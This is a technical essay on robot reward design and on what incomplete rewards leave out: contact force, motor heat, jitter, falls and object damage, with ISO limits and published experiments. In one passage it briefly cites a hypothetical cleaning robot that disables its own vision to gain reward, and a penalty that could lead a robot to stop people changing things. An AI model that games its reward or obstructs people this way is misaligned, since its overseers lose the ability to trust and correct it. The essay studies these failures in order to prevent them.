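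A second theorem gives a condition under which people end up worse off, which the result above doesn't show. The condition concerns the set of states that the resource allows and that people value at some level u or higher, ignoring the floors. This set must be compact for every u, which roughly means that no attribute can rise or fall forever without leaving the set. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete reward and any u, optimisation pushes the total value to u or below, provided that the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

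Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, x and y. Their total value is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither can fall below 0. Neth calls them happiness and beauty, but x could equally be a robot's delivery speed and y the state of the room. The reward depends only on x. The last row of the table extends the example by lowering the minimum for y to −10.

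| | x | y | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Best possible state | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Where the robot ends, floor of 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Where the robot ends, floor of −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

Lowering the minimum raises the robot's speed by another 0.07 but makes the room worse by 10. Lowering it further would add almost no speed and make the room far worse.

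The decline needn't begin at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a content recommendation system with four attributes, two of which are included in its reward. The total value rises at first, then levels off and falls, eventually dropping below the starting level whichever two are included. A designer who checked the system early would have concluded that the reward was working.

### When an omission does no harm

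The theorem describes a simplified world in the long run, and the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. Even within the model, an incomplete reward can leave people better off. If Neth's example starts at x = 2 and y = 2, the robot raises the total value from 4 to 4.25, though this is still far from the best possible.

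Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any measure of value with a worst possible level, although omissions can plainly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a simpler condition: some attribute the reward function omits is now above its lowest level, and every possible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the present one. If so, full optimisation leaves things worse than they were at the start. In the vase example, the condition holds if delivering the box but breaking the vase is worse than leaving the box undelivered and the vase intact. That is probably true if the vase is an heirloom, but probably not if it is cheap and the box contains urgently needed medicine.

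An omission can also be harmless for more practical reasons:

- The task may not compete with the omitted outcome at all, as when the robot works in an empty corridor.
- What the robot gains may always be worth more than what it displaces. In another of Neth's examples, each unit of the unmentioned attribute that the robot gives up buys a unit of something worth twice as much.
- Another term may track the omitted outcome, as the energy term in the four-term ANYmal reward does for jerky movement.
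- Something outside the reward may protect the outcome, such as a glass case around the vase. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot can't change the unmentioned attributes, and the reward values the others as people do, then every gain in reward is a real gain.

An incomplete reward can still be useful for small changes if it includes the attributes that matter most at the moment and the robot doesn't waste resources. As the situation changes, other attributes come to matter more, so someone has to keep revising the reward.

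### The inventory

The table lists what rewards like those described so far commonly leave out, with a term that could measure each outcome.

| Outcome | A term that would measure it | Why designers tend to skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Wear and heat in the robot | Estimated motor temperature and accumulated load on each joint | Simulators compute torque but usually not temperature or fatigue, and a training run is too short for wear to show |
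| Force on objects | Contact force above what each object can withstand | The simulated objects can't break, and every object needs its own limit |
| Spills, hot surfaces and liquid | Amount of liquid outside its container; temperature of whatever the robot touches | Simulating liquid and heat is slow, so most training scenes contain neither |
| Closeness to people | Distance, approach speed and contact force for each part of the body | The training scene contains no people |
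| Comfort of passengers or patients | Acceleration, jerk and pressure, or people's own ratings | It depends on the person, and ratings are slow to collect |
| Irreversible changes | A penalty for states that nobody can undo | It is hard to define which changes count |
| Rare surroundings | The usual harm terms, evaluated in unusual scenes | Nobody thought to build those scenes |
| Sensor failure | Reward for stopping safely after a fault | The simulated sensors always work |

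Some rewards include one or more of these items. The four-legged robot that keeps working after a motor fails, for example, was trained for faults. But a designer who copies a standard walking or grasping reward will probably get few of these items.

A robot can hit a person's hand too hard when its reward leaves out contact force. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick small objects from an open palm, a task in which the gripper can hardly avoid touching the hand. When the reward covered only reaching the object, the force exceeded 50 newtons, which they treat as the threshold of discomfort, in 52% of runs. They then added a term equal to 50 minus the contact force in newtons. (The published formula has separate cases for forces above and below the limit, but both simplify to this.) The share of runs over the limit dropped to 13%, and the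 robot took no longer to finish. Many of the hard contacts had therefore saved no time, and happened because the reward was the same for a hard touch as for a soft one.

The force term is so small compared with the 500-point bonus for reaching the object that a touch would have to exceed about 550 newtons to score worse than no touch. The term still works because a gentle touch earns the same bonus with a smaller penalty. After doubling the term's weight and adding terms for smooth movement and for slowing down near the hand, only 0.2% of runs went over the limit. But the simulated hand was a flat 0.5 kg plate, so the experiment doesn't show how the force would be spread over real fingers.

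Comfort is harder to put into a formula. Knox and colleagues note that a car rewarded for progress but not for passenger experience may accelerate and brake abruptly. Penalising jerk would help, but it wouldn't cover their other example, in which the driver brakes later than the passenger would like and briefly frightens them, even though the car was never in danger. They consider asking passengers to rate each trip, but the ratings are biased and could be a nuisance. Whether people use the service again may be a better measure, but it comes much too late to reward individual driving actions.

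Saisubramanian and colleagues illustrate irreversible changes by contrasting a broken vase with marks on a wall, which someone can repaint even if the robot can't. A simple penalty for any difference from the starting state would treat the two alike. Amodei and colleagues note that it would also give the robot a reason to stop people from changing anything. Comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but doing nothing can itself be dangerous for a robot that is carrying a heavy box.

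Surroundings that seem rare to a designer are often common elsewhere. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem they say emerged only after the product reached Asia. The vacuum cleaner may not have used reinforcement learning, but someone writing a reward for one could easily have overlooked that some people sleep on the floor.

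Sensor failure is a separate problem. In simulation, the software usually calculates the reward from the true state of the simulated world, so a blocked camera doesn't affect the reward directly. On a real robot, the reward may have to be calculated from the robot's own sensors, and then a sensor failure can increase it. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and learns to disable its own vision.

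### Why the gaps persist

Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why a system lacks knowledge of its side effects: the effects are hard to foresee, the system is used in a different setting from the one it was trained in, and users have different preferences. For hand-written robot rewards, separating four causes is more useful because they need different remedies.

Often the simulator doesn't compute the quantity that the reward leaves out. A physics engine can simulate a robot's motion without modelling the temperature of a motor housing or the strength of a wine glass. Measuring these in simulation requires modelling them, as some recent simulators do for damage to objects.

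In other cases the designer didn't think of the outcome. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that a robot's model includes everything the task requires and omits unrelated details. That is a sensible way to build a simulator, but it leaves out things the robot could damage along the way. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that side effects are easier to identify when they stop the robot from finishing its task. For example, dirtying a rug doesn't lower a robot's success rate the way getting stuck on it does.

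Regulatory and industry metrics don't necessarily cover what a reward function leaves out. Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that matter in driving, including fuel consumption, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects on people outside the car. The metrics they discuss, such as miles per collision, cover only two: distance travelled and a count of some unwanted event.

A third cause is that the right weight for a term depends on the user. One patient may want a robot to move slowly, while another finds slowness irritating. Even a term for obeying the law, which sounds objective, would have to vary by region and combine fines, lost time and perhaps prison in a single number. A designer who adds a term without knowing its weight has to ask somebody or guess.

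Finally, designers leave out some terms on purpose because they slow learning or make the robot too cautious. When Mulkana and colleagues doubled the weight on contact force without adding the terms for smoothness and approach, the arm moved too cautiously. The penalties on foot-dragging and jerky movement described earlier also made a walking robot explore less. Leaving out a term deliberately is more defensible than forgetting it, especially if the designer adds it later in training. The omission becomes dangerous when the designer treats the reduced reward as the full objective.

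### Comparison with the safety standards

Safety standards are a useful check because they are based on hazards instead of on what a simulator can compute. The main one for industrial robots, ISO 10218-2 (*Robotics*, 2025), covers the complete installation and not just the robot. It replaced the 2011 edition and incorporated most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 (*Robots and robotic devices*, 2016), an older document on robots that share a workspace with people. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, which deals with the robot itself, also incorporated material from ISO/TS 15066.

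ISO/TS 15066 is still in force. ISO last confirmed it in 2022 and has listed it as due for revision since June 2025. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that its contact limits haven't changed and that Annex M of the new ISO 10218-2 reproduces them. The contents list of the British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025), marks Annex M as informative but marks the annex on keeping a distance from people as normative, which means it is part of the requirements.

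The table sets some of the hazards in the standard beside the closest terms in the rewards described so far.

| Hazard in ISO 10218-2 | Closest term in the rewards | What the term misses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of stability | Penalties for tilting and falling | What or whom the robot falls on |
| Temperature and fire | Squared motor torque | Hot surfaces and hot loads |
| Component malfunction | Training with a failed motor, on one robot | Failed sensors and loss of power |
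| Falling objects | Penalty for dropping the object | What is underneath |
| Too little distance from people | Time to collision, in some driving rewards | Walking and in-hand rewards have no equivalent |
| Contact with people | Count of unwanted contacts; force on the hand in ContactRL | The part of the body, the contact area and whether the person can move away |
| Trapping a person | None | The whole hazard |
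| Cybersecurity | None | The whole hazard, though it hardly belongs in a reward |

The walking rewards are best at capturing stability, which a robot also needs to walk well, and worst at capturing hazards that involve another person.

ISO 10218-2 doesn't apply to household products, medical robots or service robots that the public can approach, so this comparison doesn't test whether a robot in somebody's kitchen complies with it. The standard also doesn't cover noise, hazards from the movement of a robot mounted on a mobile platform, or loads such as acid and molten metal. It lists these exclusions, and a reward table would be more useful if it listed its own.

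### What a contact limit would require

A penalty for each touch is much cruder than the limits in ISO/TS 15066, which sets a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. Zanella and colleagues trace the limits partly to a study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began. For impacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 permits at least twice as much force and pressure.

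To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the standard treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot's energy compresses the body tissue, and the force is greatest when the compression is. The highest safe speed just before contact is

v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H).

F_max is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the tissue, m_R is the robot's effective mass at the point of contact, and m_H is the effective mass of the body part. Suppose, with invented values, that the limit is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 40,000 newtons per metre and the robot's effective mass is 5 kg. The standard gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kg, so the robot may move at up to about 0.63 m/s. If a table behind the forearm keeps it from moving, m_H is effectively infinite and the safe speed drops to about 0.34 m/s.

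Zanella and colleagues point out that the standard's formula doesn't treat this trapped case separately, and they recommend using the lower speed for it. They also criticise the standard for estimating the robot's mass as half the moving mass plus the load, because the true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of movement. This estimate is often too cautious, but in some postures it is too low and permits a dangerous speed.

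Sharpness also affects how fast a robot may move, because the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area. A robot holding a screwdriver has to move more slowly than one with a padded gripper. A reward term that followed the standard would depend on which body part the robot might hit, what it would hit it with, and whether the person could move away, but the contact term for ANYmal includes none of these factors.

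ISO also expects these limits to change in future editions, and the healthy adults in the pain study aren't representative of the frail patients a care robot would touch.

### The case for a separate safety controller

One could object that much of this doesn't belong in the reward. A separate controller can check every command before it reaches the motors and reduce any that would break a limit. The controller acts on every run, whereas a penalty only lowers the average reward for harmful behaviour. Engineers can also test the controller on its own and change the limit without retraining the robot. ISO 10218-2 sets requirements for the reliability and fault detection of safety functions, and it is hard to see how a training penalty could meet them.

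Mulkana and colleagues used such a controller on their real robot. When the gripper's kinetic energy exceeds 0.30 joules, the controller slows the movement without changing its direction. With a moving mass of 0.93 kg, this caps the speed at about 0.8 m/s. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the contact force stayed below 10 newtons. But the policy had already learned to touch gently, so the trial doesn't show how much the controller contributed.

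They overstate the energy limit when they call it a guarantee that the force stays below 50 newtons, because the peak force in the spring model used by Zanella and colleagues also depends on stiffness. If the hand is pinned against something and absorbs the full 0.30 joules, the force reaches 50 newtons at a stiffness of about 4,200 newtons per metre, and it would be higher for stiffer tissue. The low forces in the trial suggest that the robot usually made contact with much less energy than the limit allowed.

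A controller enforces only the limits that someone gave it and that the robot's sensors can check, so it can also leave things out. A limit that protects people from pain won't protect a vase that a light push can knock over. The controller also doesn't remove the policy's incentive. If the reward function rewards speed and ignores force, the policy will keep commanding more speed than the controller allows. Mulkana and colleagues warn that replacing a policy's actions can make the movement jerky.

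A separate controller should enforce hard limits that the robot can check at every moment, such as maximum speed near a person, joint torque or an emergency stop, whether or not the reward mentions them. It is less useful for choices that the robot makes well before any contact, such as which way to go around a table or how fast to carry a full cup, because by the time a force sensor registers contact with a vase, the vase is already falling. Somebody also has to check that either the reward or the controller covers each hazard. Otherwise the person writing the reward may assume that the controller protects bystanders when the person writing the controller has only considered the robot's joints.

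## Failures that harm the robot itself

Simple rewards often produce policies that wear out a robot's motors and gears, even though designers know these parts better than anything else the robot can damage. A common cause is a reward that depends only on how well the robot tracks a target, such as a commanded speed. Policies trained on such rewards tend to switch their motor commands back and forth many times a second, which does no harm in a simulator but heats and wears a real robot.

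### How tracking rewards lead to jitter

Suppose a joint needs an average torque of 1 newton metre to hold its target. One policy commands a steady 1, while another alternates between 3 and −1 each time step. The limb is too heavy to follow such fast changes, so it responds mostly to the average. It tracks the target about equally well under both policies, so a tracking reward gives them nearly the same score.

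Heat in the motor windings grows with the square of the torque. The squared torque averages 5 under the alternating policy and 1 under the steady policy, so the alternating policy produces five times as much heat. Gear teeth also have a little play between them, so each reversal of the torque knocks them together.

Equal scores explain why training doesn't remove the jitter, but not why it appears. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in a toy problem without noise or complicated physics. A point has to reach a target on a line, and each action moves it by the amount the policy chooses. The best action is to move exactly the remaining distance, but the trained agents behaved almost like a switch, pushing hard one way or the other. If the target is 0.3 away and every action is either +1 or −1 (invented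 numbers again), the point jumps between 1 and 0 forever.

That behaviour earns a lower tracking reward than the smooth solution, so in the toy problem the fault lies in training and not in the reward. Mysore and colleagues think that the agents learn early in training to switch and then get stuck. The choice of algorithm also matters. On a simulated pendulum, two standard algorithms earned similar rewards, but one produced commands almost five times as rough as the other's. Mysore and colleagues also found that networks seem more prone to jitter when they issue commands much faster than the machine can respond.

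### The quadrotor that drew too much current

Their main test was a racing quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, whose controller has to match the rotation rates a pilot commands. They started from Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller from the same research group. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) give Neuroflight's reward in *How to Train your Quadrotor*.

That reward already had a smoothness penalty, equal to 100 times the largest change in any motor's command since the last step, where commands run from 0 to 1. Other terms rewarded reducing the tracking error and keeping motor output low while the error was small. The reward also imposed enormous penalties for commanding more than full power or switching a motor off during a turn. According to Mysore and colleagues, it consistently gave smooth control in simulation. In flight, however, the motor commands oscillated at high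 frequency and heated the motors. Only one of dozens of trained policies was controllable on the real drone.

They blame a reward tuned too closely to the simulator. Two details of the design may also have contributed. The term for low motor output was worth up to 1,000 per step, so swinging one motor across its full range at every step reduced the reward no more than running all four motors 10 percentage points harder. The policy's input also didn't include its own previous command, although the smoothness penalty depended on it.

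Mysore and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, CAPS, leaves the reward alone and adds two penalties to the quantity that training optimises. One penalises differences between the policy's commands at successive moments. The other penalises differences between its commands in nearly identical situations, which limits how much sensor noise can change them. The training procedure can directly compute how a change to the network affects these penalties, but it has to estimate the effect of a reward term from experience. In simulation, policies trained with CAPS and a reward only for tracking tracked about as well as policies trained without CAPS, and their motor commands were much smoother. For real flights, training also needed a reward for minimum thrust.

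The second remedy was a new reward, the geometric mean of scores for tracking, smoothness and suitable thrust. As with the products described earlier, a good score on one can't easily make up for a bad score on another.

| Controller, on the real drone | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Roughness of motor commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
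| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| CAPS | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |
| New reward | 4.20 | 5.86 | not given |

The roughness score is the average frequency in the commands, weighted by the strength of each frequency. Mysore and colleagues describe the drop from 22.87 to 4.86 amps with CAPS as an "almost 80%" cut in power use. That cut is relative to Neuroflight rather than to a policy trained only on tracking, which they considered unlikely to be safe to fly. The Neuroflight figures come from its single best policy. CAPS nearly doubled the tracking error, but the drone still flew acceptably.

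The policy trained with the new reward saved almost as much current and tracked better than Neuroflight, so smoother control doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But Mysore and colleagues also let the policy see its previous command and trained it on more realistic pilot inputs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone.

Even in simulation, Neuroflight was much less smooth than the conventional controller, with a roughness score of 3.23 compared with 0.29. Measuring the commands themselves might have revealed the problem before anyone flew the drone.

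Filtering a policy's commands on the way to the motors, instead of changing the policy itself, can make control worse. When Mysore and colleagues tried this on the toy problem, some filters made the policy overshoot and oscillate, and one led to a complete loss of control. A policy trained with an immediate response can overcompensate when a filter delays that response.

Since then, penalties on the change of action have become routine, and most of the walking rewards described earlier include one.

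### A vibrating robot that tracked its target best

A tracking reward ranked the smooth solution first in the toy problem, but for a four-legged robot it can rank a violent gait above a gentle one. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compared three rewards on a simulated Unitree A1. The first was a task reward for speed and turning only. The second was a hand-tuned reward much like the ANYmal formula above, with 13 extra terms, most of them added to suppress bad behaviour that a simpler reward had allowed. The third combined the task reward with a score for moving like a dog.

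The style score came from a second network trained to tell the robot's movements from those in 4.5 seconds of motion-capture data of a German Shepherd. The robot earned a higher score when the network classified its movements as the dog's. The style score had a weight of 0.65 and the task reward 0.35.

Escontrela and colleagues measured energy use as the cost of transport, the motors' mechanical power divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed. A value of 14 means that moving the robot one metre takes as much work as lifting it 14 metres.

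| Reward | Speed when told 0.4 m/s | Cost of transport | Speed when told 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.42 | 14.03 | 1.61 | 5.18 |
| Hand-tuned | 0.41 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| Task and motion capture | 0.36 | 1.07 | 1.52 | 1.12 |

The task-only policy moved by vibrating its feet violently against the ground. It used about nine times as much energy as the hand-tuned policy at the lowest speed and nearly four times as much at the highest. Yet it came closest to the commanded speed at three of the four speeds tested, so a designer who looked only at speed tracking would have picked it.

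All these energy figures come from simulation, because Escontrela and colleagues thought the task-only policy was too violent to run on a real robot. The damage is therefore a prediction, though a believable one. The cost of transport also counts only mechanical work, so it leaves out the heat a motor produces while it pushes hard without moving.

The policy with the motion-capture score ran on the real A1 and switched from a pace to a canter as the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s. The score measures only how closely the robot's movement resembles a dog's, but the policy also used little energy, probably because dogs move efficiently. Imitating a dog wouldn't necessarily protect a robot from loads or temperatures that have no equivalent in a dog.

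### Broken knees on small footballers

Impacts, like vibration, can break a robot's gears. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained small humanoids to play one-against-one football. The robot, a Robotis OP3, is 51 cm tall, weighs 3.5 kg and has 20 motors. The impact of its foot on the ground or the ball overloaded the knees and broke gears, so the team added a penalty for peaks in knee torque above 5 newton metres.

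The usual squared-torque penalty is poorly suited to preventing jolts because it adds up effort over the whole run. In an invented example, a knee applies a steady 2 newton metres of torque, with a jolt to 10 once every 50 time steps. The steady torque adds about 4 per step to the squared torque, while the jolt adds an average of only 2. A policy can therefore lower the penalty more by reducing the steady torque than by removing the jolt. A penalty on torque above 5 newton metres would apply only to the jolt.

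Haarnoja and colleagues also rewarded an upright posture, because the real robots tended to fall forwards. Even with the extra reward terms, the robots walked at 0.57 m/s, compared with 0.20 m/s under the previous scripted controller.

The commands also passed through a filter that mixed 80% of the previous output with 20% of the new command. Unlike the filters in the toy problem, this one was present during training, and the policy could observe its state, so the policy could learn to allow for the filter's delay.

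The knee penalty didn't prevent wear on other parts. The robots' performance declined quickly, mainly because the hip joints came loose or the position sensors lost their calibration, and the robots needed regular maintenance. The researchers had modified the hips to spread the load and added bumpers to the torso. Mechanical changes like these can be the better fix when a part is too weak, but they don't help a designer who uses the same reward on an unmodified robot.

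### A reward with a smoothness term that still failed

A smoothness term doesn't guarantee a policy that works on hardware. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write rewards for making a Unitree Go1 robot run at 2 m/s. In one prompt, they described only the task. In the other, they added safety instructions, telling GPT-4 that the policy would run on a real robot and asking for steady movement, a torso height of about 34 cm, a level body, smooth leg movement and joints kept away from their limits.

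For each prompt, the model generated rewards over several rounds, and the search kept the reward whose policy did best on the task in simulation. Neither policy in the comparison below was trained with randomised physics.

| | Without safety instructions | With safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward measures | Speed, change of action, rotation of the body | Speed, change of action, torso height, tilt, joint limits |
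| How it combines the terms | Sum | Product |
| Speed in simulation | 1.83 m/s | 1.70 m/s |
| Speed on the real robot | 0 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Distance on a 5 m track | 0 m | 4.17 m |

The policy trained without the safety instructions made the robot drag three feet and its hip along the ground as it ran. When this policy was tried on the real robot, the robot fell on its face at the starting line. In simulation it had been faster than the policy trained with the instructions, so selecting by simulated speed would have picked the policy that failed.

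The first reward's lack of a height term may explain the difference. A missing smoothness term can't, because both rewards penalised abrupt changes of action. Under the second reward, a torso 15 cm too low (an invented figure) would cut the height score to exp(−5 × 0.15) = 0.47, which would roughly halve the whole reward for the step because the terms multiply. Under the first reward, a dragging hip may even help a robot by reducing the body rotation that the reward penalised.

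The two rewards also differ in how they treat tilt and joint limits, how they combine their terms, and the shape of the speed term, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered most. It compares only one finished reward of each kind, but it does show that a few sentences about the real robot led the language model to write a reward that worked much better on hardware.

Other policies in the same study moved so jerkily that they often triggered the motors' power cut-off. Ma and colleagues had trained these policies on the reward with the safety terms, but with badly chosen ranges for the randomised physics. The same reward worked well with better ranges, so these failures aren't evidence against the reward.

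### Heat that builds up over minutes

A policy that moves the robot smoothly can still overheat a motor. In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) built a walking robot version of Disney's snowman, with a heavy head on a slim neck inside a warm costume. When the robot looked up and slowly turned its head, a policy trained without a temperature term in its reward brought one neck motor to 100 °C within 40 seconds. They then stopped the test to protect the motor.

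The reward included a squared-torque penalty, but this didn't prevent overheating, and the published weights suggest that the penalty was too small. According to the thermal model, a constant torque of about 1.9 newton metres eventually brings the motor to the 80 °C limit. At a weight of 0.001, that torque reduces the reward by less than 0.004 per step. A neck joint 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) away from the animator's pose reduces it by 0.4, about a hundred times as much. The robot could therefore earn more reward by holding the pose and letting the motor heat up.

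Raising the torque weight would penalise the same effort just as much when the motor is cold. Müller and colleagues instead gave the policy the motor temperatures as inputs and limited how fast each neck motor may warm up. In degrees per second, the limit is

0.312 × (80 − T),

where T is the current temperature. At 70 °C the motor may warm by about 3 degrees a second, and at 79 °C by only 0.3. At 85 °C the limit is negative, so the motor has to cool by about 1.6 degrees a second, which is as fast as the model allows with no torque at all. The reward subtracts twice the amount by which the temperature breaks this limit.

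With this term, the robot repeated the same movement for an hour, and the motor averaged 77 °C in the last minute. As the motor neared its limit, the policy moved the head closer to horizontal, where it takes less torque to hold. The average joint error in that last minute was 0.14 radians, about 8 degrees. A slightly drooping head is acceptable in an entertainment robot if it keeps the neck working.

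Four-legged robots can also overheat when they carry loads. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a real A1 walked with a 3 kg load. Under the baseline policy, overheat protection stopped it within about 7 minutes. A policy with motor temperatures as inputs and a temperature term in its reward kept it walking for over 27 minutes without a thermal stop, and it followed commands about as well. Such overheating would not show up in a simulation without a thermal model, or in a hardware test that ended too soon.

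*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) keeps an existing walking policy and trains a second one to correct its commands. The temperature term is almost zero while the motors are cool, and its weight rises exponentially above about 50 °C. Like the limit on Olaf's neck, the term depends on both the motor's temperature and how fast it is changing. Including the rate of change gives the policy quicker feedback, because a hot motor stays hot for a while whatever the robot does next.

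### Hard landings and falls

Olaf's footsteps were also too loud. Müller and colleagues added a penalty on sudden changes in the vertical speed of each foot. They capped the penalty because the physics engine sometimes produces huge jumps in speed at contact, which would disrupt training. On the real robot, the penalty lowered the average sound level by 13.5 decibels, cutting the sound power to roughly a twentieth. They expect gentler steps to reduce wear too, but they did not measure it.

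A training episode usually ends when the robot falls. This discourages falling, but it also means that nothing that happens afterwards affects the return. A gentle fall can therefore score the same as a destructive one, and the policy isn't trained to protect the robot's head or hands on the way down.

Going limp is a poor way for a humanoid to protect itself in a fall. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways for the Unitree G1 humanoid to respond to a fall, and found that accelerations and joint forces were highest when the motors produced no torque and the robot collapsed. An emergency stop that cuts motor power could therefore make a fall worse for the robot.

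Training a policy to fall well requires continuing the run through the impact and measuring the damage. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises contact forces on the head, torso and pelvis. A second reward term penalises forces on the whole body but gives less weight to the ankles, which carry the robot when it stands. One of the paper's tests pushes a standing robot in 72 ways, varying the strength, direction and body part pushed.

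*SafeFall* (2025) keeps the ordinary walking policy and adds a network that predicts falls. Once a fall is unavoidable, a protective policy takes over. Compared with unprotected falls, the G1's peak contact forces were 68.3% lower and its peak joint torques 78.4% lower, and the system prevented 99.3% of collisions involving fragile parts such as sensors and hands. The walking reward can stay unchanged if the predictor reacts in time.

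### Matching symptoms to missing terms

Damage alone doesn't prove that the reward is missing a term, since poor training or an inaccurate simulator can cause the same symptoms. The measurements below help identify the physical fault. Scoring the damaging run and a gentler one with the written reward, as suggested earlier, then helps show whether the reward is the cause.

| Symptom | Term that is probably missing or too weak | Measurement that would confirm it |
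|---|---|---|
| Joints buzz or tremble while tracking stays good | Change of action | Frequencies in the logged motor commands, in simulation and on hardware |
| The battery drains quickly at normal speed | Mechanical power and motor heat | Current draw and cost of transport |
| The robot stops after several minutes of work | Motor temperature, with temperature as an input | Temperature of each motor over a long run with a load |
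| Gears break although average torque is low | Peak joint torque | Highest torque at each foot strike or kick |
| Footsteps are loud | Foot speed at landing | Vertical foot speed just before contact, and sound level |
| The robot drags its hip or feet | Torso height or foot clearance | Torso height and a list of the parts touching the ground |
| Falls damage the head or hands | Contact force on each body part, with the run continuing after the fall | Peak force on each part during falls from many directions |

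## Failures that harm objects and people nearby

Designers can miss damage to nearby objects, such as a broken plate, because it doesn't stop the robot from working, whereas worn gears eventually do. In most simulators, a plate dropped onto the counter doesn't break, and the run counts as a success if the plate lands in the right place.

*OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds mechanical, thermal and liquid damage to two household simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa. In most of its 32 tasks, the robot can reach the goal by an easy route that risks damage or by a more careful one that doesn't.

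### A health score for every object

The robot and each object start with a health of 100, and a health of 0 means complete destruction. If an object has several parts, its health is that of its most damaged part. At every time step, the software subtracts from health the new damage caused by all three sources, and nothing restores lost health.

To calculate mechanical damage, the software takes every contact force on a part and splits it in two. One component points along the direction in which the part is accelerating and captures knocks and drops. The other is at right angles to it and captures squeezing, or pushing against something that can't move. Adding up the sizes of each kind gives F∥ and F⊥, and then

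load = α F∥ + β F⊥

damage = Λ × max(load − E, 0).

E is the load that the part can bear unharmed, and Λ sets how quickly it loses health beyond that. The weights α and β set how sensitive it is to knocks and to squeezing. Balaji and colleagues publish the values they used, including these:

| Object | α (knocks) | β (squeezing) | E | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
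| Plate | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Coffee cup | 1.0 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 |
| Bag of flour | 0.1 | 0.1 | 150 | 100 |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1.0 | 70 | 0.2 |

Suppose a gripper squeezes a motionless wineglass with a force of 20 on each side (an invented figure). The net force on the glass is zero, but the formula adds the sizes of the two forces and halves the total, which gives a load of 20. That is 5 above the glass's limit, so the glass loses 500 points and breaks in a single step. A plate held in the same grip would lose no points.

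Heat and liquid also cause damage only above a threshold, in proportion to the excess. The robot loses one point per step for every degree above 40. A laptop can touch 20 simulated particles of liquid without damage but loses five points per step for each extra one, so 40 particles destroy it in one step.

The reward subtracts the total damage:

r = task reward − w × (mechanical + thermal + liquid damage).

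The same penalty term works for any task. The designer doesn't have to write separate terms for plates and laptops, but does have to give each a health score.

### What the damage term changed

Balaji and colleagues tested this reward on three tasks. They counted a run as safe if the robot finished the task and every object's health stayed above 95.

| Task | Starting point for training | Safe completion without the damage term | With it |
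|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | From scratch | Almost 0% | Over 80% |
| Moving a cup of water | A policy that imitates people | 20% | 100% |
| Shelving a cereal box | A policy that imitates people | 13% | 33% |

The plate task is the clearest test of the damage term because the researchers trained one policy with the term and one without it. The robot starts with the plate in its gripper above the counter. The task reward includes a penalty at each step equal to the plate's distance from its target, and a large bonus when the plate arrives. With this reward alone, the robot learned to drop the plate.

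Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the plate starts 30 cm above its target and the robot acts 20 times a second. A dropped plate lands after about five steps, and the distance penalties add up to about 1. Lowering it at 10 cm/s takes 60 steps, and the penalties add up to about 9. Both methods earn the same bonus, so dropping the plate scores about 8 points more. The damage term had a weight of 2 in this task. With the plate's published values, a knock one unit above the limit subtracts 20 points, which is more than dropping the plate gains.

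The cup experiment is less conclusive. The researchers first trained a policy to copy 50 human demonstrations, half of them unsafe. That policy always finished the task but did so safely in only 20% of runs. After reinforcement learning with the damage term, every run was safe. However, the researchers trained no comparison policy with the same reinforcement learning but without the damage term, so the extra training itself may explain some of the improvement. A run also ended with a large penalty if anything's health reached zero, so the result reflects the combined effect of a penalty and termination.

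In the cereal box task, the shelf also held glass bottles and a wineglass. The researchers left the imitation policy, which turns random noise into a movement, unchanged and trained a second network to pick noise that leads to better movements. The robot did less damage and completed the task about as often as before, but two-thirds of the runs still failed or broke something. One likely reason is that this method can only choose among movements the original policy can produce.

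### Completed tasks that did damage

Other experiments by Balaji and colleagues show how much damage can go unmeasured when results are reported only as a success rate. These experiments involve no reward, so they can't show what a reward leaves out.

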